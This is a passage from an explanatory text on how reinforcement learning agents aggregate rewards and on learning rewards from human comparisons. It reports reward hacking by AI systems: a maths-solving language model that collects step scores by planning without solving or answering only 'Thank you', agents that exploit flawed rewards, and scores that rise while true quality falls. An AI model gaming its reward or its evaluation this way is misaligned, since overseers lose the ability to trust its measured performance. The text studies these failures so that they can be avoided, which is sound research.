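Learned estimates are almost never exactly equal, so under a strict priority the second goal may never affect a decision unless near-equal estimates count as ties.

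The scale matters just as much for soft maximin. If the designer measures damage in units ten times smaller, the safety scores become -10, -2 and 0, and the timid option wins. If the units are ten times larger, the scores become -0.1, -0.02 and 0, and the bold option wins. Soft maximin removes the threshold, but the designer still has to choose a scale, which has much the same effect as choosing a weight.

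With dozens of goals, nearly every action may harm at least one, so doing nothing can look best. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agent ask a person for help when soft maximin rules out the action that scores highest under a plain sum and no other useful action is available.

### Soft maximin against a threshold

Smith and colleagues compared their rule with a threshold method by Peter Vamplew and colleagues in four small grid worlds. In two of them, an agent delivers bottles along a corridor and may drop one if it carries two. Dropped bottles break in one version, but the agent can pick them up in the other. In the Doors world, the agent can save time by leaving doors open, which counts as damage. In Sokoban, the agent has to move a box out of its path, and the quickest option is to push the box into a corner, where it gets stuck.

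Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every test 100 times. The table gives average scores during training, where higher is better.

| World | Soft maximin | Threshold | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | -0.47 |
| Sokoban | -10.29 | 10.76 | -14.97 |

Soft maximin beat the threshold clearly in one world and narrowly in two, but did far worse in Sokoban. After training, the best of the new rules and the threshold performed almost equally well. The new rules' advantage was therefore mostly in making fewer mistakes while learning, which matters for an agent that learns in the real world. The scores are a weighted sum in which one unit of damage cancels 10 to 50 units of performance, so even this comparison depends on the choice of weights.

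The failure in Sokoban was largely due to the scale of the safety scores. When the researchers multiplied them by 10, soft maximin scored 10.92 there, slightly more than the threshold method had scored on the original scale. But the same change lowered soft maximin's score for breakable bottles from 6.54 to 4.44, and multiplying by 100 lowered it to -3.49. Multiplying by 10 also lowered the threshold method's score for breakable bottles, to -0.22, but its threshold had been tuned for the original scale.

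The results also depended on when the agent applied the curve. In the main experiment, the agent estimated its total future score for each goal, then transformed the totals. When it transformed the reward at each step instead, soft maximin lost its lead with breakable bottles and did much worse than the threshold in the Doors world.

A further test suggests why the agent learned faster with the soft rule. Smith and colleagues rounded the safety estimates before transforming them, which hid small differences from the agent. With breakable bottles, its score was 6.61 when they rounded to the nearest 0.01, 4.08 to the nearest 1, and 1.39 to the nearest 100. A threshold similarly hides all differences among scores that meet it, so an agent that uses one has less information to learn from.

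## Does changing the objective avoid the errors of reward design?

A designer can change how an agent combines its rewards without changing the rewards themselves. Tang and colleagues recommend this because rewards often have a clear meaning, as when a portfolio's daily return measures how much money it made that day. If the designer adds bonuses and penalties to the return until the agent behaves well, the resulting number no longer measures anything in particular. Changing the aggregation rule keeps the daily return intact and lets the agent maximise the quantity that people will judge it by, such as the Sharpe ratio.

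A new objective can also suit the way people write rewards. Most of the experts who designed rewards for Hungry Thirsty asked how good each state was, and few considered what the rewards would add up to. Veviurko and colleagues argue that this approach is enough for an agent that maximises its largest single reward, as long as better states have larger rewards and the goal has the largest. In the bicycle example, the agent gained a net point each time it rode forward and back. The largest single reward on those loops is 2, while the move that reaches the goal earns more than 100, so an agent that maximises its largest reward rides to the goal.

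Maximising the largest reward would not have fixed the Hungry Thirsty rewards, though. Participant 25 gave the highest of the four rewards, 1 point, for being neither hungry nor thirsty. An agent that maximises its largest reward could reach that state once and go hungry for the rest of the run. The task was to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible, which calls for a sum, so the experts were right to add up the rewards but chose the wrong values for them.

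### Landing craft and walking robots

Nägele and colleagues tried a new objective on a simulated lunar lander. The agent lands a craft in random wind, earns points for landing safely and loses a few for using the engines. A real craft should also avoid high speeds, which cause frictional heating, so they subtracted a penalty for the top speed of the whole run:

$$\sum_t r_t - c\,\max_t v_t$$

Here $v_t$ is the speed at step $t$, and $c$ sets how much speed matters. They compared this with the usual approach, which subtracts $c\,v_t^2$ at every step.

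The two penalties can rank descents differently. Suppose one craft descends 16 metres at 4 metres per step, and another covers the same distance in six steps of 1 metre and two of 5. The squared speeds add up to 64 for the first craft and 56 for the second, so the summed penalty is lower for the second, although its top speed is higher.

Nägele and colleagues trained five agents for each of several values of $c$. The agents with the penalty on top speed consistently found a better trade-off between points and top speed than the others, as one would expect, since only their objective included top speed. The result is good evidence that penalising the quantity one cares about helps. But the designer still has to choose $c$ and set the points for landing and the deductions for fuel by hand.

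In three simulated tasks, Tang and colleagues kept the standard rewards and changed only the rule for aggregating them. They trained agents with four random seeds for each rule.

| Rule | Lunar lander | Hopper, a one-legged robot | Ant, a four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Smooth landing with little fuel | Good on most measures | Stable, efficient walking |
| Maximum | Erratic flight and hard landings | Lunges and loses its balance | Runs too fast and rolls over |
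| Minimum | Cautious descent | Stops using its joints and falls | Stays low and collapses |
| Sum plus maximum | Much like the sum, slightly riskier | High rewards, but sometimes falls | Fast and unstable |
| Sum minus variance | Stays in the air until the run ends | Steady, with slightly lower rewards | Steady, with longer runs |

Changing the rule clearly changes the behaviour, but none of the new rules was a general improvement on the sum. Maximising the minimum reward made the lander cautious, as a designer might hope, but made the Hopper useless. The Hopper earns points for staying upright and moving forward, and loses some for effort. Its lowest reward usually comes from a high-effort step, so the agent makes no effort. It then falls over, which ends the run, but this isn't penalised because ending a run early can never lower its minimum.

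When an agent maximises the sum of its rewards, falling loses it all the points it would have earned by staying upright. The bonus for staying upright therefore discourages falling only if the agent's objective adds up the rewards. This weakens the claim that rewards keep their meaning when the objective changes. A daily return may keep its meaning, but a bonus chosen to produce good behaviour under a sum may not.

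The lander hovers for a different reason. A landing or a crash brings one very large reward or penalty, which raises the variance. Suppose a landing earns 100 points on the last of 50 steps, and every other step earns nothing. The sum is 100 and the variance is $100^2/50 - 2^2 = 196$, so the agent scores $100 - 196 = -96$ for landing and 0 for hovering. If the designer divides all the rewards by ten, the sum is 10 and the variance is 1.96, so landing scores about 8 and the agent should land. Subtracting the variance brings back the problem of choosing weights, because the result depends on the units of the reward.

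### Two studies of the same portfolio

Finance offers a better test, because investors already judge strategies by the Sharpe ratio. The ratio isn't a sum of daily rewards, so earlier agents received a daily reward that only approximates each day's effect on it. Nägele and colleagues compared that reward with the exact ratio, which their agent could maximise by using a memory. The agents divided their money among 11 sectors of the US stock market between 2006 and 2021. Each trained on five years of data. The researchers used the next year to select the best agent and the year after to test it, and repeated this for ten overlapping periods.

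| What the agent maximises | Sharpe ratio in training | In the selection year | In the test year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approximate daily reward | 10.51 ± 1.65 | 1.43 ± 0.18 | 0.53 ± 0.26 |
| The exact ratio | 13.33 ± 1.14 | 1.35 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.09 |

Agents trained to maximise the exact ratio achieved a higher ratio on their training data, but the advantage disappeared on new data. Nägele and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and expect the exact ratio to do better once realistic market simulators reduce the overfitting. For now, the fall from 13.33 to 0.51 matters far more than the choice between the exact and the approximate objective.

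Tang and colleagues later repeated the experiment with recursive aggregation. In the test years, their method had an average Sharpe ratio of 1.12 ± 0.92 over five random seeds, compared with 0.48 ± 0.79 for the memory method and 0.29 ± 1.22 for the approximate reward. They also report that it was the best or close to the best in eight of the ten years.

This is weak evidence, because the spread is large. If the five seeds are independent, the gap of 0.64 between the two exact methods has a standard error of about 0.54, so chance could easily produce it. All the methods were also tested on the same ten years of one country's stock market. And Tang and colleagues tuned several training settings for this task, which would favour their method if they didn't tune its rivals in the same way.

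There is also no obvious reason why recursive aggregation should perform better, since the memory method already maximises the expected ratio exactly. In another experiment with the same learning algorithm, Tang and colleagues note that their version combines expected rewards, which isn't the same as averaging the result over whole runs. If their method performs better on new years of data, the likely cause is less overfitting or better settings, not a more accurate objective.

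Maximising the evaluation measure also makes any flaw in that measure part of the objective. Suppose a portfolio gains 1% in one month and 2% in the next. The mean is 1.5%, the standard deviation is 0.5% and the Sharpe ratio is 3. If the second gain were 5%, the investor would be richer, but the mean would be 3%, the standard deviation 2% and the Sharpe ratio only 1.5. An agent that maximises the Sharpe ratio would therefore choose the 2% gain over the 5% gain.

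### When only the best moment counts

The results are more convincing for searches in which the agent keeps modifying something and only the best version matters. The cost of each version is known exactly, so the reward leaves little room for error. An ordinary agent's reward at each step is the reduction in cost, which is negative when the cost rises. Nägele and colleagues instead rewarded the agent for the lowest cost it reached at any point.

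In one task, agents had 20 steps to simplify diagrams of quantum processes by removing as many nodes as they could. The ordinary agent eventually did as well as the agent with the new objective, but it needed about twice as much training. In another task, agents searched for quantum programs that prepare certain states. The new objective improved performance, averaged over training, by 3% to 62% in the five versions of this task. It made almost no difference in the search for new error-correcting codes.

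A small test problem suggested two reasons for the faster learning. The new objective's updates were less noisy and, on average, pointed in a different direction. In runs of many hundreds of steps, though, the agent learns slowly at first, because before training it mostly makes things worse and so gets no reward for nearly the whole run.

Veviurko and colleagues found a similar advantage for the maximum when an agent must reach a goal. Their simplest example is a chain of five states. The agent gets 1 point whenever it enters or stays in the last state, and a smaller reward $x$ for entering or staying in the middle one. During training, they skipped some of the updates for the goal, because real agents seldom reach it early on. The advantage of the maximum grew as they skipped more updates.

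For example, let $x = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. With a sum, staying in the middle forever is worth $0.8/(1-0.9) = 8$ and staying at the goal is worth 10, but the agent's estimates rise to these values gradually. After 20 updates, its estimate for the middle is about 7.0. If it has updated the goal only twice, its estimate for the goal is $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$, so it stays in the middle. With a maximum, one update sets the value of the goal to 1, and the value of the middle never exceeds 0.8 unless the agent goes on to the goal.

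They also tested the idea in mazes where the agent steers a ball to a goal. One reward depended on the length of the true path, and they made it sparser by giving it only in every second, third or fourth cell. Two standard algorithms often failed with the sparser versions when maximising a sum of rewards, but both worked with all of them when maximising the largest reward. An agent that keeps track of its largest reward so far has no reason to stay where it earned that reward, since leaving can't reduce the maximum.

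Veviurko and colleagues tuned this reward by hand using the ordinary algorithms, so the comparison didn't favour their method. The tuning also shows that optimising the maximum still required reward design. Another reward, based on the straight-line distance to the goal, ignored the walls, and its results depended heavily on the layout of the maze.

In two harder tasks, a robot arm has to push or slide a puck to a target. With the same reward function, one of the algorithms learned both tasks when it maximised the largest reward and failed completely when it maximised the sum. However, the comparison was only with the plain algorithm, without the special techniques that researchers already knew these tasks needed. The measure of success also suits the maximum, because a run counts as a success if the puck or ball reaches the target at any time. It doesn't have to stay there, and an agent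 that maximises its largest reward would have no reason to keep it there.

### Which errors change the winner

The three routes on the earlier map show how different errors affect each rule. Route A gives rewards of 3, 3, 3 and 3; route B gives 0, 0 and 9; and route C gives 5 and 2. The table lists the winning route after each change to the rewards.

| Change to the rewards | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Minimum |
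|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | C | B | A |
| Subtract 3 from every reward | C | C | B | A |
| Square every reward | B | B | B | A |
| Change A to 11, 3, 3, -5 | A | C | A | C |
| Record C's 5 as 15 | C | C | C | A |
| Record A's last 3 as -7 | B | C | B | C |

Subtracting 3 from every reward lowers route A's sum by 12 and route C's by only 6, which changes the route with the highest sum. It lowers every route's mean, maximum and minimum by 3, so the rankings by those rules stay the same. When runs differ in length, the ranking by sum therefore depends on where the designer puts zero.

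If all runs have the same length or never end, the zero point doesn't affect the ranking under a sum either, but it can still affect learning. With $\gamma = 0.99$, adding 5 to every reward in a task that never ends adds 500 to the value of every state. *Reward Centering* (2024) reports that such shifts changed how well standard algorithms performed. When the algorithms subtracted an estimate of the average reward, they performed about equally well whatever the shift and learned much faster.

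Squaring the rewards keeps their order but changes the gaps between them. On a map where nothing happens by chance, optimising the maximum or minimum reward depends only on the order, so this error doesn't affect the agent's choices. Veviurko and colleagues claim this advantage for the maximum. It disappears when outcomes are uncertain, because the agent then averages over runs and the gaps matter again.

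A designer could use a potential, a kind of hint that provably leaves the best policy unchanged when the objective is the sum of rewards, to add 8 to route A's first reward and subtract 8 from its last. Route A's rewards would then be 11, 3, 3 and -5. Its sum is still 12 and its mean is still 3, but its maximum rises from 3 to 11, which beats B's 9, and its minimum falls from 3 to -5. Switching to the maximum therefore protects the designer against a badly chosen zero, but removes the guarantee that potentials leave the best policy unchanged.

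The last two rows show errors in a single reading. One false high value is enough to change the winner under the maximum, as is one false low value under the minimum.

Random errors cause the same trouble on a larger scale. Suppose a run has 100 steps with equal true rewards, and each recorded reward has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The largest recorded reward is then on average about $2.5s$ too high, and the smallest is about $2.5s$ too low. The error has a standard deviation of $0.1s$ in the mean and $10s$ in the sum, but both errors average out to zero over many runs.

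More training doesn't remove the error in the maximum, because the error is upward on every run. With $s = 1$ and true rewards of 5, the agent will record a maximum of about 7.5 on average, so it will prefer these readings to a place with reliable sensors and a true reward of 7. It can also raise its recorded maximum by taking a larger number of noisy readings, since the largest of 1,000 errors averages about $3.2s$. An agent that maximises the largest reward therefore favours places where the reward is least reliable.

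### Is a new rule more than a new reward?

Nägele and colleagues showed that an agent with a memory can treat any function of one run's rewards as a sum of new rewards. This raises the question of whether changing the objective is any different from changing the reward. In the lunar lander, let $h_t$ be the highest speed so far, starting from zero. The reward for each step is then

$$r_t - c\,\max(0,\ v_t - h_t)$$

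If the speeds are 2, 5, 4 and 6 and $c = 1$, the penalties are 2, 3, 0 and 1. They add up to 6, the top speed. A designer could have written this reward by hand.

An even simpler method is to give the agent a single reward at the end of the run, equal to the full value of the objective. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is about agents that edit summaries of the shape of data, suggests this for agents that discount their rewards, because discounted stepwise rewards no longer add up exactly to the objective. The agent gets less guidance during the run, but the designer can add some in the form of a potential.

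On this view, a new rule doesn't let the designer express anything new. The extra expressive power comes from the memory. The only difference is that a person chooses a formula and a program works out the rewards from it, instead of a person writing the rewards.

One good reply is that the designer may be unable to add a memory. With the state unchanged, recursive aggregation can evaluate policies by their largest reward or their Sharpe ratio, which ordinary rewards on the same states often can't do. The benefit is limited, though, because the best policy for such objectives often depends on past rewards, and an agent without a memory can't follow it.

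The other reply is that adding memory converts an objective into an ordinary reward only if the objective is a function of a single run. A goal that depends on all of a policy's runs together, such as maximising the lower of two average scores, can't be converted this way, so a new objective does add expressive power for such goals.

For maxima, minima and Sharpe ratios, the main benefit of changing the objective is that a program derives the rewards instead of a person. The experts in Hungry Thirsty went wrong because they didn't work out how their rewards would add up, and a program that derives rewards from a formula does this reliably. The formula is also easier to criticise, because anyone can see what it means to subtract the top speed, but few people would recognise the same aim in a list of penalties for new speed records.

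Someone still has to choose the formula, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge is a new design decision that may take expert knowledge or trial and error. Designers may also choose a formula for convenience, as they often do with the sum. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) describes an agent that explores by looking for places where its value estimates are most wrong. Its designers thought the average error was the most natural objective, but they didn't know how to estimate the current policy's average from data collected under other policies, so they used the maximum instead.

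### A wrong reward under every rule

The earlier theorem about imperfect proxies also applies to any new objective that can be converted into an ordinary reward on a larger state. In principle, an agent can therefore still exploit flaws in such an objective.

The table applies four rules to three outcomes in the earlier intersection example, where the reward is -0.01 for each step, +1 for getting across and -10 for a collision. For each rule, it shows the highest crash rate at which driving is still better than waiting.

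| Rule | Safe crossing | Crash halfway | Never moves | Crash rate the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.8 | -10.1 | -1 | Up to about 16.5% |
| Mean | 0.04 | -1.01 | -0.01 | Up to about 4.8% |
| Maximum | 0.99 | -0.01 | -0.01 | Anything below 100% |
| Minimum | -0.01 | -10.01 | -0.01 | None |

With the maximum, a crash does not lower the score, because the agent still has its earlier rewards of -0.01. With the minimum, a perfect crossing scores no higher than never moving, so any risk of a crash keeps the car parked. The mean is the best of the four rules, but an agent using it still accepts a crash on about one crossing in 21. None of them produces a car that drives and is acceptably safe, because the collision penalty is the wrong size.

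A better rule can still make a flawed reward far less harmful. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a language model that solves mathematics problems. A reward model, trained on human judgements of whether each step of a solution is correct, scored the steps. Cheng and colleagues trained the language model on either the sum of these scores or a close approximation of their minimum. The minimum suits the task because one wrong step ruins a solution. They also tried adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the roughly 8,000 problems. Before training, the model averaged 39.5% on five sets of test problems.

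| Rule | Learned scores only | With known answers for a tenth of the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Collapses at training step 25 | Collapses at training step 25 |
| Minimum | Reaches 49.3%, but reward hacking begins around step 270 | Reaches 53.3% and remains stable |

The reward model gave high scores to steps that planned a solution. When these scores were summed, the language model could collect them without solving anything, so it learned to plan and stop there. Taking the minimum instead removed that incentive and allowed more than ten times as much training before the next failure, in which the language model gave empty answers or wrote only "Thank you." The reward model did not penalise such a step, and the answer contained no other steps that could lower its minimum. The Hopper that falls over at once exploits the same weakness. Cheng and colleagues saw this failure in every experiment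 that relied on the learned scores alone. Known answers prevented it only when combined with the minimum.

The known answers helped because they contained information that the learned scores lacked. An aggregation rule can't add such information, because its only input is the list of rewards. If two runs produce the same list, every rule gives them the same result. Suppose a care robot earns the same rewards whether it scratches an itch gently or presses hard enough to cause severe pain. The sum, mean, maximum and minimum of its rewards will then be the same in both cases.

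## How does learning a reward from human feedback compare?

A person can supply the information that a list of rewards leaves out by watching two attempts and picking the better one. A reward model learns from many of these choices, so nobody has to write down what makes an attempt good. But the designer still needs a rule for combining the model's predictions, and an agent can exploit errors in a learned reward just as it can in a written one.

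### From comparisons to a reward

The method repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts, and a program picks pairs of short clips from its behaviour.
2. A person watches each pair and picks the better clip, or calls them equal.
3. A program fits a reward model, $\hat r(s,a)$, to the person's answers.
4. An ordinary learning algorithm improves the policy under the predicted rewards, which produces new behaviour to compare.

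Fitting the reward model requires a formula that turns rewards into predicted choices. Most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let $\hat R(\sigma)$ be the sum of the predicted rewards in clip $\sigma$. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma_1) - \hat R(\sigma_2))}}$$

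Only the difference between the two sums matters. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The program adjusts the network to make this loss as small as possible over all the comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \log P(\text{preferred clip} \succ \text{other clip})$$

If the two clips' sums differ by 3, the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the person choosing the clip with the higher sum. That comparison adds about 0.05 to the loss if the person chooses that clip and 3.05 if they choose the other, so confident wrong predictions add the most.

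Researchers who train language models this way usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. In the standard arrangement, which the textbook account *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, a copy of the model from before this stage of training serves as the reference, $\pi_0$. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

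The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how much the two policies differ and is 0 if they are identical. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. The reward model was trained on behaviour close to the reference, so its predictions are less reliable for behaviour further from it.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Earlier researchers had learned rewards from comparisons in small problems or with hand-written features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made the method work with neural networks on much harder tasks. They relied on fresh comparisons to keep the reward model accurate, and did not penalise the policy for drifting from its starting point.

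"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" first tested learned rewards on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, with the true rewards hidden from the agent. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per pair. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on the Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

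Christiano and colleagues had no reward function for a backflip, so they compared 900 pairs of clips themselves in under an hour. From these comparisons, a simulated one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

Collecting comparisons throughout training mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so its rallies went on endlessly. The reward model had been trained only on early clips of a clumsy player, which included nothing like these rallies.

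### The sum inside the reward model

The usual model adds up the predicted rewards in each clip and compares the totals using the Bradley-Terry formula. Adding them up is an assumption about how people judge clips, which the formula itself doesn't require. This assumption affects the prediction for routes A (3, 3, 3, 3) and B (0, 0, 9) on the earlier map. Their sums are 12 and 9, so the usual model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 0.95. A person who judges a route by its best moment compares 3 with 9, and on the same scale prefers B with probability 0.998.

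People like this probably exist. Route B ends with its best moment, and according to the peak-end rule in psychology, people remember an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end. *PREFAB* (2026) cites evidence that this strongly affects how they rate experiences afterwards.

If the person judges a route by its peak reward but the model assumes they sum the rewards, the fitted rewards have to compensate for the mismatch. One way is to give each step of route A a reward of 0.75 instead of 3, and lower the second reward of route C (5, 2) to 0. The sums are then 3, 9 and 5, which equal the three peaks, so the model predicts the person's choices perfectly. But 0.75 is only right for a route with four such steps. If the agent finds one with eight, the model gives it 6 points and ranks it above route C, while the person would still rank it below because its best step is worth only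 3. The agent will therefore learn to string together mediocre steps.

Even if people really do add up rewards, comparisons between clips of the same length can't determine where zero should be. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that adding a constant to every reward changes both clips' sums equally. Yet on the map, subtracting 3 from every reward changed the best route from A to C. In a task that gives the agent -1 per step until it reaches a goal, an agent trained with that reward shifted to +1 learns to avoid the goal forever. Christiano and colleagues prevented this by changing their tasks so that the agent's actions no longer affected the length of a run.

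The comparisons may also provide little information about how much better one clip is than another. If a person always prefers a return of 11 to 5, and 5 to 0, we learn only this order. We can't tell whether the person would swap a certain 5 for an even chance of 11 or 0. The Bradley-Terry model estimates the gaps from how often people give inconsistent answers, but the inconsistency may depend more on how hard the clips are to tell apart than on how much people care about the difference. Asking people to compare gambles would provide the missing information, but the usual method only has them compare one clip with another.

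### Do people judge by regret?

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how good the decisions in a clip were, not what the clip earned. When nothing happens by chance, they define the regret of a clip as

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*$ is the value of a state under the best policy. Regret is 0 if every action was optimal and positive otherwise. The model puts the difference in regret into the same formula in place of the difference in sums.

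Suppose two vans each start five steps from their destinations, and every step has a reward of -1. One clip shows a van driving two steps closer, and the other shows a van driving two steps further away. The rewards in both clips sum to -2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose between them at random. The first clip has a regret of $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$, while the second has a regret of $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. The regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip with probability 0.98, which seems much more plausible.

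To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid and asked them to compare clips. After removing those who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people. Guessing at random gives an average loss of 0.69 per answer. On answers they hadn't been fitted to, the sum model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model had a loss of 0.57. The regret model also needed fewer answers to produce a nearly optimal policy, but both models produced one with enough data.

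This is fair evidence that people take account of where a clip starts and ends. But it comes from one small game, and the participants had learned its rewards in dollars before they judged any clips. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which they are less likely to do as tasks get harder.

Fitting a sum of rewards when people judge by regret may do less harm than expected. Without chance or discounting, the network would learn $r + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$ for each step, which is the true reward plus a hint with $V^*$ as its potential, and such hints leave the best policy unchanged. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this mix-up. The hint does not solve the problem of the missing zero, however, because potentials cancel around a loop. If the true reward is $-1$ per step and the fitted rewards are all 2 too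 high, the agent still gains by driving in circles.

It would be more dangerous if people instead judged a clip by the sum of its rewards plus the value of its last state, without subtracting the value of the first. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) both model people this way. Suppose people like clips that end with a taxi at a petrol station, because it can then carry more passengers. A network that attributes this preference to the clip's own rewards will reward the taxi for arriving at the station but won't penalise it for leaving. The hints that sent the bicycle round in circles had the same flaw.

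Designers can avoid some of these differences by showing people complete runs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the sum and regret models agree on runs that begin and end in the same state, if nothing happens by chance. But a single answer about a long run gives little information about which steps were good. Another approach, studied in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), is to get people to answer in the way a chosen model assumes. The paper also explains that many researchers keep the sum model because it makes a reward simpler to fit and much existing work builds on it.

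### Can a reward model learn the missing memory?

A reward that also depends on earlier steps would solve the problem for the person who judges by the peak. It could equal the increase each time a route reaches a new maximum and zero otherwise, so the rewards would sum to the peak on a route of any length. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists a few early methods that let the learned reward depend on more than the current step.

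A more recent example, *PrefMMT* (2024), uses a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to predict a reward for each step from the whole sequence of states and actions. The rewards are still summed in the Bradley-Terry formula, but the network learns how much weight to give each step. During training, the agent gets the reward predicted for the latest step in a window of recent steps, and anything before that window can't affect that reward.

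*RLAF* (2025) handles tasks whose stages the agent must complete in order. It replaces the person who compares clips with an automaton, a small program that tracks which stages are complete. The method provably finds a nearly optimal policy if the comparisons are consistent, the reward model is flexible enough and the agent explores sufficiently. But someone has to write the automaton, so the method suits goals that people can already state precisely.

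*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) describes a program that learns from the moments when a person steps in to correct a robot. One hypothesis in the paper is that the person's opinion of the robot rises to a peak and then falls until they intervene. The program alternates between estimating when the peak occurred and fitting a value function to the resulting comparisons. The peak determines which moments the program compares, but the agent's objective is still the sum.

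None of these methods uses people's answers to choose freely between a sum, a maximum and a minimum. This would be hard from comparisons alone, because many combinations of rewards and rules fit the same answers. The difficulty exists even when the rule is fixed. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) observes that a model can get the total for each run right but divide it wrongly among the steps, and then fail on new runs. To address this, it gives more credit to the states that best predict the rest of the run. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people give reasons for each choice, which adds information that no assumption about the steps can supply.

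### When the score rises and the quality falls

A reward model can predict people's choices well before training and still become a bad target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a language model with three possible answers to a question. It gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a poor one 2% of the time, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. If only the poor answer has this feature, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the poor answer earns the most. This hardly matters at first, because the model rarely gives that answer.

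With the penalty for drifting, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A lower $\lambda$ allows more optimisation.

| Price of drift, $\lambda$ | Share of poor answers | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
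| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The reward rises in every row. Quality also rises at first, as good answers replace mediocre ones, but then falls sharply as the poor answer replaces the good ones.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this pattern carefully. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a large reward model, the "gold" model, played the part of the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from most of those labels. The researchers then optimised against the small models and tracked the gold score. They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the gold score followed

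$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much early optimisation helps, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly the reward model's errors offset that benefit. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues found their best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

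Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. Penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point only had the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. They also compared two sizes of policy, which is too few to settle whether larger policies over-optimise more. The larger one gained less from training but over-optimised no more than the smaller one. In contrast, the simulated agents of Pan and colleagues exploited flawed rewards more as they became more capable.

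Later experiments showed the same pattern elsewhere. Some methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, and that correcting for answer length doesn't solve the problem. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model was trained on medical questions, with its answers scored against a written list of criteria, and an independent test measured its progress. The test score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. By step 600, the gap had grown from 29 to 44 percentage points.

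A system's score can rise without the system getting better at its task, even when no training is involved. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a search over prompts for a system that looks for defects. One prompt raised the system's score for giving the right reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% because the prompt's wording imitated the reference answers, but the system got no more precise at identifying defects.

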